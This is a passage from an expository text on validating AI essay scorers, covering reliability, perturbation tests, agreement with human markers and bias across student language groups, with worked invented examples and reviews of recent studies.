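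Examiners also disagree with each other, so it would be unreasonable to expect software to reach a QWK of 1. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) uses the examiners' own agreement as the standard. GCSEs are the national examinations that most English pupils take at 16. The data were 32,534 answers to mock papers in five subjects, and about 15% of the answers included handwriting. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The paper averages each model's QWK with the two examiners and compares that average with the QWK between the examiners.

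| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

In every subject, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. Cheaper models did nearly as well.

Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which wrote the mock papers, and the English result rests on only eight questions. Picking the best model after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its performance. But the sample is large, the examiners marked separately, and the models had no special training, so this is good evidence that current models can serve as a second marker on such papers. How high a standard that is depends on who the human markers are. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), most examiners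 in England are current or former teachers and have taught for 20 years on average. Graduate students marking their first set of Athens essays might agree with each other less, so software could match them without marking as well as the models Fox and colleagues tested.

A model's harshness also needs to be measured separately for each task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most neutral models on the GCSE English essays, but it was the harshest of 11 models on the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, where its scores averaged 31% of the score range below the trained markers' scores.

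Good results on one type of question may not carry over to another either. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five models with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots, and found that performance depended heavily on the task. They distinguish accuracy from rank order because software can match the spread of human marks and still rank the answers wrongly. For example, the Athens software could award as many 13s as a historian would but give them to different students.

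### What consistency buys

Random error makes scores vary without connecting them any more closely to understanding. How much this costs follows from the definition of reliability. Lee and Harris define it as the share of score variance that is not random error, which under the usual assumptions is also the squared correlation between a score and the average the student would get over endless repeats. So

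correlation of scores with understanding = correlation without random error × √reliability.

Page used the same relation in reverse, dividing by the square root to estimate how the computer would compare with perfectly reliable teachers.

Suppose, using invented values, that a historian's scores would correlate at 0.9 with understanding if nothing random affected them, but a single historian's scores have a reliability of only 0.5. The software reads more narrowly, so its scores would correlate at only 0.7 with understanding under the same condition, but their reliability is 0.98.

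- One historian: 0.9 × √0.5 = 0.64.
- The software: 0.7 × √0.98 = 0.69.
- Two historians, averaged: 0.9 × √0.67 = 0.73.

The average of two historians' scores has a reliability of 0.67, from the Spearman–Brown formula 2r ÷ (1 + r) with r = 0.5 (1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67). So the software does better than one historian, although it misses more of what matters, but worse than two. Its advantage over one historian is fragile, because if that historian's reliability were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the historian would reach 0.70 and match the software.

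Further repetition helps the historians much more than the software. Three historians would reach 0.78. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, so a large panel would approach 0.9 but never pass it, and the software could not pass 0.7 even with a thousand runs.

The same relation makes the GCSE result less surprising. If the two examiners' errors are independent and QWK behaves like a correlation, a scorer that matched their shared judgement perfectly, with no random error, would agree with each of them at √0.65 = 0.81 in English. GPT-5.5's 0.75 is between the examiners' 0.65 and that maximum. A program can therefore agree with examiners better than they agree with each other and still miss some of what they have in common. To do this, it needs to be consistent and mostly right, and consistency is the easier of the two for software.

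A fixed error doesn't lower reliability. Lee and Harris note that if an analyst includes bias in the calculation, it should be grouped with the true differences between students, which raises reliability. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) report that their essay scorer had good consistency, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92, but its scores showed signs of unfairness across topics when compared with human scores.

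### Moss's question

In 1994 Pamela Moss, an American researcher in educational assessment, asked in the title of an article whether there can be validity without reliability. The formula above suggests not, since a score with zero reliability has zero correlation with understanding. But the formula assumes that markers work separately and are interchangeable, and Moss doubted that all good assessment works like that.

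The chapter *Theory Under Construction* describes the alternative, in which several experts read all of a person's work, consider how the pieces bear on each other, and discuss it until they reach a conclusion. Universities already make hiring and tenure decisions this way. Moss worried that demanding reliability everywhere favours standardised tests over complex work, on which markers find it hard to agree, but she did not want to abolish reliability. The seminar teacher who raised Ana's score used the sort of evidence Moss had in mind, but had no colleagues to discuss it with.

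Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. If it means particular statistics, such as correlations between markers, there can be validity without it, because those statistics suit some problems and not others. If it means that the evidence is credible enough to support the conclusion, there can't be validity without it. Someone who uncritically accepts weak evidence may reach the right conclusion by luck, but their reasoning is still unsound. On this view the teacher can defend Ana's 12 without a correlation coefficient, but needs evidence such as notes from the seminar, not just a fond memory. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also traced unnecessary controversy to inconsistent definitions of reliability.

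Norris reports in *Trustworthiness and Consistency* that the philosopher Robert Ennis also wanted testing specialists to say "consistency" instead of "reliability", because the public takes "reliability" to mean accuracy. A department could easily adopt this by telling students that the software gives nearly the same score each time, since "98% reliable" would mislead most of them.

Ten years after her article, Moss and a colleague published evidence relevant to her proposal in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment* (Schutz and Moss, 2004). They studied a trial in Connecticut in which experienced teachers judged new teachers' portfolios. The readers worked in pairs and discussed each portfolio until they agreed on a score from 1 to 4, with 2 as the pass mark. Three pairs read the same portfolio and gave it 1, 3 and 4. The pairs largely shared a view of good teaching and cited much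 the same evidence, including a video of a class discussion. One pair stressed the moments when the teacher got beyond simple question and answer, while another mentioned those moments as exceptions to a dull lesson. All three pairs gave a second portfolio a 1.

The readers in each pair agreed after discussion, but whether the new teacher passed still depended on which pair read the portfolio. Moss's method therefore needs a second group to read some of the same work, which is the kind of check it was meant to replace. But Schutz and Moss also found a fault in the usual remedy for disagreement, which is to split the work into parts and have different people score each one. This tends to make the scores more consistent while hiding that the whole supports two reasonable readings.

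The same could happen with the Athens essays. If two historians gave Ana 9 and 13, and each could defend the score from her essay, averaging them to 11 or tightening the rubric until both gave 10 would make the figures look better. The department would learn more by keeping both scores and asking what each historian saw in the essay.

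## Testing whether scores follow understanding

If one historian gives Ana 9 and another gives her 13, a program that gives her 9 agrees with one of them, but that agreement doesn't show what Ana understands. Much research on automated scoring still relies on comparisons like this. Al Mohazie (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Assessment in Education*, reviewed twelve studies and found that their validity evidence often concerned agreement between scores. Little of it concerned the construct or the consequences of using the scores.

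Agreement with human markers is weak evidence that scores follow understanding, because a program can come close to markers' scores without judging the work as they do. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 55 scripts of five short essays each. Without sample essays, the models' average mark was typically 13 marks out of 100 away from the average of five human markers. When the prompt included five sample scripts with their marks, the gap fell to 3.2 marks, less than half the 6.8 that typically separated two human markers. Yet the models' ranking of the scripts had a correlation of 0.03 with the humans' ranking, so the samples had helped the models match the usual marks without helping them tell better essays from worse ones.

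The result is weak evidence against the models, because the markers hardly agreed on the ranking either. A single marker's reliability was 0.035, which by the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of five markers a reliability of about 0.15. Even a perfect scorer could expect a correlation of only √0.15 ≈ 0.39 with that average. These essays can't show whether the models judged well, but they do show that a program can have a small average error without distinguishing good work from bad.

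Four tests come closer to showing whether scores follow understanding. Two measure how the score changes when an essay is altered. The other two compare the scores with information the department has about the students from other sources.

### Changing something irrelevant

This test follows directly from the written statement of what the grade means:

1. List features that the statement doesn't mention, such as length, vocabulary and spelling.
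2. Choose essays from across the range of scores and make a copy of each that differs in only one of those features.
3. Ask a historian, who doesn't know which version is the original, to confirm that the reasoning is the same.
4. Score both versions under the same settings, average the differences, and compare the result with the gap that matters for a decision, such as the one point between 12 and 13.

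*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports a thorough version of this test on a system that scores answers about handling difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a student project. Language models from the GPT-5 family check each answer for particular behaviours, and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The assessment is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so writing quality should not affect the score. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in several ways. The effect size in the table is roughly the change in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

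| Change to the answers | Average score (originally 3.11) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a retelling of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Put random errors in 30% of the characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Put random errors in 40% of the characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
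| Simplify to a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Raise to a first-year university reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Pair with a different question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pair with a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Padding did not raise the system's average score. Retelling the scenario made the answers 77% longer but left the average unchanged, and repeating the answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this drop with an earlier study of a neural scorer, in which the same repetition raised scores by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Their system also handled spelling errors until the text was barely legible.

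Of the additions, only the stock sentence raised scores, and Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence. They reasonably describe the effect of reading level as small or negligible for versions up to about six school grades apart. But average scores rise almost steadily from the simplest version to the most complex, by 0.33 points in total. An equivalent shift on the Athens scale would be about one point, enough to get a student into the seminar.

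Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test. The answers averaged only 54 words, so padding might be harder to detect in an 800-word essay. The design may explain much of the resistance, because the models look for named behaviours rather than giving an overall impression. If so, a department that asks a chatbot for a mark out of 15 shouldn't expect the same protection.

### Weakening the reasoning

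Padding would not change the scores from a program that gave every answer a 3, so the department also has to show that scores fall far enough when the reasoning gets worse.

Researchers have less often studied whether scores follow understanding. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of argumentative essays and compared 82 scored traits with a framework for argument quality. Most traits concerned rhetoric and language, and few concerned whether the reasoning is sound or whether the writer addresses opposing views. High agreement on rhetoric and language doesn't show that a program can follow an argument.

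A history department could use the method by which Huang and colleagues made worse versions of English test answers. They had a model rewrite each answer, quoting to it the official description of a poor level on one criterion and telling it to keep the other criteria, the meaning and the length (within 10%) the same. For the Athens essays, the alteration could replace the explanation of a source with a description of it, or use a source to support a conclusion that it contradicts. Historians should score both versions, because the software's score ought to fall by as much as theirs does.

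*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes harmless and damaging changes to scientific papers reviewed by language models. The harmless changes included switching from American to British English and adding minor language errors. The damaging changes altered a building block of a paper's argument, and people checked the altered papers. The automatic reviewers did not detect the faulty reasoning.

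A test can also leave the student's work unchanged and alter the material that comes with it. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models physics answers along with deliberately wrong solutions, which might have a flipped sign or a value ten times too large. The models' average mark differed from the human mark by 8% of the marks available with the correct solutions and by 32% with the wrong ones. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct. The Athens department could put a mistake in its notes on the sources, such as a claim that Pericles opposed democracy, and see whether students who knew better lost points.

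### Ana's and Ben's essays

Suppose the department makes both kinds of alteration to the two invented essays, Ana's of 600 words and Ben's of 900. Two historians mark every version without knowing its origin, using the criterion "uses the sources to support the claim". All the scores below are invented.

| Version | Historians' average | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's essay | 11 | 9 |
| Ana's essay, padded to 900 words with restatement | 11 | 11 |
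| Ana's essay, with descriptions in place of explanations of her sources | 8 | 9 |
| Ben's essay | 10 | 13 |
| Ben's essay, cut to 600 words by removing repetition | 10 | 11 |
| Ben's essay, with each source connected to his claim and the length unchanged | 13 | 13 |

Length changes the software's score by two points in either direction but doesn't affect the historians' scores. Ben leads Ana by 13 to 11 when both essays are 900 words and by 11 to 9 when both are 600, so length accounts for half of his original four-point lead. His seven sources are an obvious possible cause of the other half, and the department could test that by removing five of them.

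Without her explanations, Ana's essay loses three points from the historians and none from the software. Ben's result suggests the same problem but is harder to interpret. If the software had already given him the maximum of 5 for evidence, that score couldn't have risen, however well he connected his sources. The department should therefore look at the criterion scores as well as the total, and include essays whose scores have room to change.

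Two essays can only suggest what to test. With 30 essays, if the score differences between versions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √30 = 0.27 points. Chance alone would then be very unlikely to produce an average shift of one point.

### Looking beyond the essay

The department could test whether scores follow understanding by using groups whose knowledge of Athens it can rank in advance. Three groups would write the Athens essay under the same conditions: third-year students who have taken Greek history, first-years who haven't started the unit, and third-years in English literature who have never studied Athens. The software and the historians would grade the essays with names and years of study removed, and the department would compare the gaps between groups in each set of scores. The literature students are included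 because third-year history students also write better than first-years, so a gap between those two groups could come from prose alone. If the software scores the two third-year groups alike while the historians put the Greek history students well ahead, the software is probably scoring prose.

Yeadon and colleagues compared marks for essays written by people and by AI models. Human markers gave the two sets almost identical averages, 66.2 and 66.4, but language models gave lower marks to the AI-written essays in nearly every condition. The lower marks may reflect a weakness that the human markers missed, or they may reflect the essays' style. Altering some of the essays would help distinguish these explanations.

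The remaining test correlates the scores with another measure of the same ability. The measure shouldn't depend on fluent prose, or it will share the fault the department is looking for. For Athens, a short exercise could ask students what each of six sources can and can't show. Because length may be related to both measures, the department should also calculate the correlation that remains after allowing for it:

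r(score, exercise | length) = (r_se − r_sl × r_el) ÷ √((1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_el²))

Here r_se is the correlation between the essay score and the exercise, r_sl between the score and essay length, and r_el between the exercise and essay length. Suppose r_el is 0.30. The software's scores correlate at 0.35 with the exercise and 0.60 with length, while the historians' correlate at 0.55 and 0.25. After allowing for length, the software's correlation with the exercise falls to 0.22, while the historians' falls only to 0.51. A good deal of the apparent link between the software's scores and students' understanding therefore came from essay length.

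### The OpRaise study

OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project of psychologists and AI researchers, published *AI in University Assessment* in May 2026. The publication compares the marks three language models gave 761 psychology essays with the official marks staff had already given them for the students' degrees. The essays came from 125 student volunteers at three English universities and covered 87 assignments. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), published that October, analyses the same essays more fully.

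Corsi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 27 prompts, which varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they included about the usual spread of marks, and whether the model had to give an overall judgement or assess one criterion at a time. They used 153 of the essays to pick the best prompt for each model, then measured accuracy on the other 608.

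Each model marked consistently. When OpRaise had the models re-mark a sample of 100 essays over five days, the ICC was 1.00 for Gemini and Claude and 0.97 for GPT-5.4. Gemini gave an identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The ICC between models was 0.91, but according to Corsi and colleagues, this type of ICC describes the reliability of the three models' average mark. The equivalent for a single model is about 0.77, which is consistent with the QWK of above 0.74 for every pair. All three models chose the same degree band for only 56% of the essays.

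Agreement with the human marks was much lower. The table gives results for a weighted average of the three models. British degrees have five bands (a first starts at 70, for instance). The mark gap is the average distance from the human mark on a 100-point scale.

| University | Essays | Same degree band | Mark gap | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
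| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Marks at Nottingham had a standard deviation of 6.8. If they followed a bell curve, a program that gave every essay the Nottingham average would miss by about 5.4 marks, so a gap of 5.2 is only slightly better. The same calculation gives 6.9 for Cambridge and 8.9 for Manchester Metropolitan. By this measure, the models learned something useful at Cambridge and very little at the other two, although the rank correlations show that they could put essays partly in order.

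Every model marked the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low. An essay with a human mark of 75 typically lost several points, and one with 50 gained several. OpRaise's compression score, which would be 1 if a model spread its marks as widely as the markers did, ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. The error persisted even though some prompts warned the models against it. Averaging the three models didn't remove it either, because they all made the same kind of error.

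Marks also rose with length, vocabulary range, sentence complexity and the use of words that connect ideas. These relationships were small but statistically significant for the models and broadly negligible for the human markers. Vocabulary range was the best predictor of the combined mark, mainly because of Claude and Gemini.

This is the clearest case of consistency without matching validity because the researchers measured both on the same essays. Random error in the software's marks lowers their correlation with human marks by only about 2%, since √0.97 is 0.98. Running the software more often therefore won't noticeably raise its correlation of 0.36 with the human marks at Manchester Metropolitan. Agreement between the models isn't independent support either, because they share a tendency to give middling marks and could share other tendencies.

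In the same study, the prompts that brought Claude and Gemini closest to the human marks contained no rubric, and GPT-5.4's best prompt contained only grade boundaries and the names of the criteria. All three prompts included the usual distribution of grades. The best prompt for each university was unstable, so other essays might have produced different best prompts. But if a model matches the markers best when its prompt omits the criteria, that agreement can't be evidence that it applies them.

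### What the human marks leave uncertain

Each essay in the OpRaise study had one official mark, so nobody knows how closely two markers would have agreed. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on British psychology degrees, in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. If the correlation between markers equals the reliability of one marker, a perfect scorer would correlate with a single human mark at somewhere between √0.47 = 0.69 and √0.93 = 0.96. The 0.65 at Cambridge could therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it. The 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan is low even compared with 0.69, unless marking there was much less consistent than in the earlier research.

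The same uncertainty affects compression. Random error makes human marks more spread out than the real quality of the essays. If the compression score is a ratio of standard deviations, a perfect scorer would get 0.69 to 0.96, not 1. Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham is within that range, so it might not be a fault. Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge is well below it, and random error could explain that score only if the markers' reliability were about 0.22.

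Noise in the human marks could also hide a link with style. Suppose vocabulary range correlates at 0.30 with the software's marks. If the human marks had an equally strong underlying link to vocabulary but a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.21. This could explain part of the difference that OpRaise found. The university's headline that AI rewards "style over substance" also goes further than the data, because good students may simply use a wider vocabulary. Unlike Walsh and Ivan, OpRaise didn't alter the vocabulary of any essay to see whether the mark changed.

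It is also unclear why results differed so much between universities. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. But Corsi and colleagues report a smaller standard deviation at Nottingham (6.8) than at Cambridge (8.6), and a narrow range usually makes it harder to rank essays, not easier. The conditions also differed, as all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework.

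Even reliable marks record what markers thought of an essay, and the markers may have missed or misjudged what the student understood. A second set of marks would show how much random error the benchmark contains, but checking whether the markers were right requires a separate measure, such as the source exercise.

### The Cardiff essays

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (August 2026) found a worse result in a smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a Cardiff University course in ChatGPT. The essays were about 1,500 words long and were marked against seven criteria. The study tested four conditions: the rubric alone, the rubric with all the essays in a single chat, and two in which the models also saw human marks, with or without the markers' feedback.

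Repeat marking was again fairly consistent. Five runs on 15 essays gave ICCs between 0.84 and 0.97 for GPT-4o and between 0.50 and 0.91 for GPT-5.1, depending on the criterion. The average overall mark was close to the human average, ranging from 3.6 points below it to 7.3 points above.

For individual essays, a model's mark rose by only 0.038 points for each extra point from the human marker. An essay with a human mark of 50 could expect about 66 from the models, and one with 80 about 67. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that a single human marker per essay is a weak standard. Random error in that marker's judgements would flatten the relationship, but under the usual assumptions a perfect scorer's slope would equal the marker's reliability. Even with a reliability of 0.47, that slope would be more than ten times as steep as the models'.

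Differences from the human marks were larger on individual criteria than on the overall mark. In one condition, GPT-4o's average for content was 16 points above the human average, and in another its average for presentation was 8 points below. Marking all the essays in one chat produced the highest and most compressed overall marks, so a department should score each essay in a fresh chat. Showing the models human marks and feedback helped only slightly and inconsistently.

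Kay and colleagues chose ChatGPT because students were likely to use it to predict their marks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to current models, but GPT-5.1 Instant also compressed the marks, as did the newer models in the OpRaise study.

### Why the GCSE results look better

Fox and colleagues found that the best models agreed with GCSE examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all newer than the versions in the OpRaise study. Newer models may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but Fox and colleagues also found that smaller, cheaper models did nearly as well as the largest, so the task probably matters more than the model.

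Yeadon and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because they gave the same models different kinds of physics work. The models' rankings correlated with the markers' at 0.61 to 0.69 on university exam questions, even without a solution to compare against, at 0.82 to 0.89 on school and textbook questions with the official solution, and at 0.83 or higher on scientific plots. On essays, the correlation was close to zero. The answers to the structured questions came from older AI models, and students' answers might be harder to mark, but the gap between the structured questions and the essays is very large.

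GCSE questions are mostly short, and their mark schemes specify what earns each mark. One maths question in the study awards a mark for a correct method and another for the answer 42. A psychology essay can succeed in many ways, and a longer essay gives the marker more to weigh. The GCSE marking also gives clearer evidence about the software because two examiners independently marked every answer.

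English is the GCSE subject closest to a university essay, but it is marked for different things. In the creative writing question that Fox and colleagues print, 16 of the 40 marks are for technical accuracy, including range of vocabulary and sentence structures. A model that favours a rich vocabulary is therefore partly following the mark scheme. In a psychology or history essay, the same preference would introduce construct-irrelevant variance.

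*Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, November 2026) supports the idea that detailed criteria help, even for longer reasoning tasks. The study used 668 written answers to medical questions that students had researched online. Human raters had applied 160 specific criteria, such as whether the student named at least one necessary examination. Baumartz and colleagues combined scores from eleven automated scorers, mostly built on general language models, and trained a simple classifier to sort the answers into two or three levels of performance. The classifier reproduced the levels from the human ratings almost perfectly, and the scores for reasoning and content helped most.

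That result conflicts with the finding that software mostly responds to style. However, sorting answers into two or three levels is easier than giving each a mark, and searching many combinations of scores for the most accurate one tends to overstate accuracy. Page successfully predicted creativity from commas and word lengths, so a score labelled "reasoning" may not measure reasoning. Human ratings were still the benchmark, and nobody altered the reasoning in an answer to see whether its level changed.

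The Athens department should run the test on Ana's essay even if it scores evidence with similarly specific yes-or-no questions about each source.

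## Comparing scores across groups of students

Suppose the department keeps the invented formula that adds 0.005 points for every word and 0.5 for every source. Of the 200 students, 50 learned English as a second language. They understand Athens as well as their classmates and cite as many sources, but their essays are 120 words shorter on average. The formula treats all 200 essays identically, but these 50 students score 0.6 points lower on average. One of them who scores 12.4 typically understands as much as a classmate who scores 13, but only the classmate gets into the seminar.

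The loss would hardly show in figures for the whole class. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, it accounts for less than 2% of their variance, so the department has to compare the groups directly.

### What the *Standards* ask for

The 2014 *Standards* contain four views of fairness, which Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, set out. Applied to the Athens essay, they are:

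- Equitable treatment during testing. All 200 students work under comparable conditions, and the same rules apply to their essays.
- Access to the construct. Nothing in the task stops students from showing what they know, such as instructions they can't follow.
- Lack of measurement bias. Students from different groups who understand Athens equally well get similar scores.
- Validity of individual interpretations. What the department concludes from a score is true of the particular student, not just of students on average.

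The length formula meets the criterion of equitable treatment but shows measurement bias, so it violates the *Standards*' condition that scores mean the same thing for all test takers. Messick (1998) similarly argued in *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* that fairness depends on comparable construct validity across groups. However, Camilli and Newton hold in *Doing Justice to Fairness* that fairness has no agreed place within validity and that questions of justice extend well beyond the *Standards*.

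Rodriguez and Thurlow ask whether the construct itself leaves out what some students know. Their example is wild rice cultivation, a centuries-old practice among American Indian communities in Minnesota that draws on science, mathematics and history. Comparing scores would not reveal that a test had ignored this knowledge.

The revised *Standards* had not been published by March 2026, when AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access Files* page still listed the 2014 text as the newest English edition. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that the measurement specialists who responded wanted the next edition to cover AI and automation.

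### Two measures of a gap

The simplest measure compares the software's average for a group with the markers' average for the same essays:

raw difference = (software's average − markers' average) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Testing organisations often treat a difference beyond 0.10 in either direction as a warning, but one group's figure means little until the department compares it with the others. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, trained a scorer on 10,875 American school essays and tested it on 2,000 more. Its raw difference was above 0.10 for every racial and ethnic group, from 0.146 for white students to 0.178 for a small mixed category. The scorer rated every group too high, but by similar amounts, with only 0.03 between the largest and smallest differences.

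The other measure asks whether students of equal standing get equal scores from the software. Standing here means the true score, which is the average an essay would get from all the markers who might have read it. The department fits

software's score = a + b × true score + c × group

where group is 1 for students who write in their first language and 0 for the rest. The number c is the gap between students whose essays deserve the same score. The two invented cases below, with a standard deviation of 2 points, show how the measures work.

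| | Markers' average | Software's average | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, first-language writers | 9.0 | 9.4 | +0.2 |
| Case 1, second-language writers | 9.0 | 8.6 | −0.2 |
| Case 2, first-language writers | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Case 2, second-language writers | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

In Case 1 the markers find no difference between the groups, so the whole 0.8-point gap comes from the software. For students of equal standing, this is a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, whatever the value of b.

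In Case 2 the software reproduces the markers' one-point gap. It adds nothing to that gap if its scores rise point for point with the true scores (b = 1). Several earlier studies found that software squeezes scores towards the middle, which makes b less than 1. If b were 0.6, a one-point gap between the groups' true scores should shrink to 0.6 points in the software's scores. Since the gap is still one point, the software would be giving first-language writers 0.4 points more than equally good second-language writers, even though both raw differences are zero.

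Equal-standing comparisons can mislead because the department never sees true scores. Suppose it uses a single marker's scores instead, and half of the variation within each group is marker error. Among the students in Case 2 to whom the marker gave exactly 9, the first-language writers come from a group that averages 9.5, so their true scores average about 9.25. The second-language writers' true scores average about 8.75. Perfect software would therefore appear to favour the first-language writers by half a point. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, correct for this by using estimated true scores, which requires two markers for at least some of the essays.

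Neither measure can detect a bias that the software shares with the markers. If the historians in Case 2 unconsciously mark down unidiomatic English, some of the one-point gap is their error, and the software has copied it. If both groups did equally well on the short source exercise proposed earlier, the department should question the historians' scores as well as the software's.

Rodriguez and Thurlow think a large enough disparity can be reason enough not to use a test, even without any such analysis. They would not use a diagnostic test that sent 80% to 90% of students of colour but only 10% of white students to remedial reading, whatever its technical quality. That judgement is about consequences, so it wouldn't show whether the Athens department's scores were wrong, though it might still be a good reason not to act on them.

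### Evidence on language background

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest comparison of students at roughly the same level. Gayed used Gemma 3, an open-weight model fine-tuned on 480 other essays, to score 12,100 TOEFL essays from 0 to 5, with 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages. Human raters had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within the same band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. Of the essays that human raters placed in the low band, the model moved 51% of the European group's up to medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

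The model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Uneven training data doesn't explain this gap, because Korean speakers wrote 56 of the training essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52.

The width of the score bands might explain why the model scored some language groups more generously than others within the same band. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group with many high essays probably has more of its medium essays near the top of that range. Gayed's figures fit this explanation well. Across the eleven languages, those with a larger share of high essays were generally scored more generously within bands (the rank correlation is 0.96). Hindi speakers, who are in neither regional group, rank near the top on both measures. But the same pattern would appear if the model were treating signs of a writer's first language as evidence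 of weak English. Gayed leaves the question open, and only the raters' original scores, which the public data don't include, could settle it.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared language models with PEG, a descendant of Page's program that now uses more than 800 text features. American third and fourth graders, many of them still learning English, wrote the 541 essays. Each model received the rubric and five sample essays with their scores. The table shows agreement with a trained marker, measured by QWK.

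| Scorer | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

All four scorers agreed less with the marker on English learners' essays. Some of the difference may be statistical, since QWK falls when a group's scores are close together. In Gayed's study, German speakers had the lowest QWK of the eleven groups (0.53), mainly because few of their essays were in the low band. The model put 76.5% of the German speakers' essays in the right band, close to the average for all groups.

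Huang and Wilson therefore used three further measures, two of which compare the size of the scorers' errors between the groups. PEG's total scores, on a scale from 6 to 30, were 0.69 points further from the marker's for English learners than for other students. The size of the language models' errors in total scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

The results reversed on the remaining measure, which adjusts for the marker's score. English learner status explained another 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the language models' errors, which was statistically significant, and another 0.6% for PEG, which was not. Huang and Wilson conclude that the models have subtler inequities than PEG, but the difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is weak support for that conclusion. The comparison also uses one marker's scores in place of true scores, which can create a small gap where none exists.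 Markers agreed closely on the 57 essays that two of them scored (a QWK of 0.91), so the distortion should be small, but the effects are small too. As Huang and Wilson describe them, none of the measures shows whether the errors helped or hurt English learners.

### Telling the software who wrote the essay

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a conference paper from March 2026, suggests that adding a line to the prompt saying that a student writes in a second language can by itself change the score. The paper reports how ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale, with and without a rubric and with and without information about the writer's background.

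Background information raised scores by 2.22 points on average, and the rubric lowered them by 3.04. With both in the prompt, scores were about the same as with neither. However, the two models then agreed with each other much less (a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.76 with the rubric alone), so individual students' scores changed more than the average did.

The results don't clearly support the researchers' suspicion that newer models inflate marginalised students' scores to seem fair. White students' scores rose by 1.73 points, about as much as Hispanic students' scores, while Black and Asian students' scores didn't change significantly. The researchers also invented the information on religion and family income, because the original data lacked it. The safer conclusion is that information irrelevant to the quality of the writing changed the score, which is reason enough to leave it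 out.

Leaving out a student's race or ethnicity doesn't make the scoring blind. Badola and colleagues trained a small model to guess a writer's race or ethnicity from the essay alone. It was right about 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always guessing the largest group. The signal is weak, but a scorer could pick it up.

### An audit of one course

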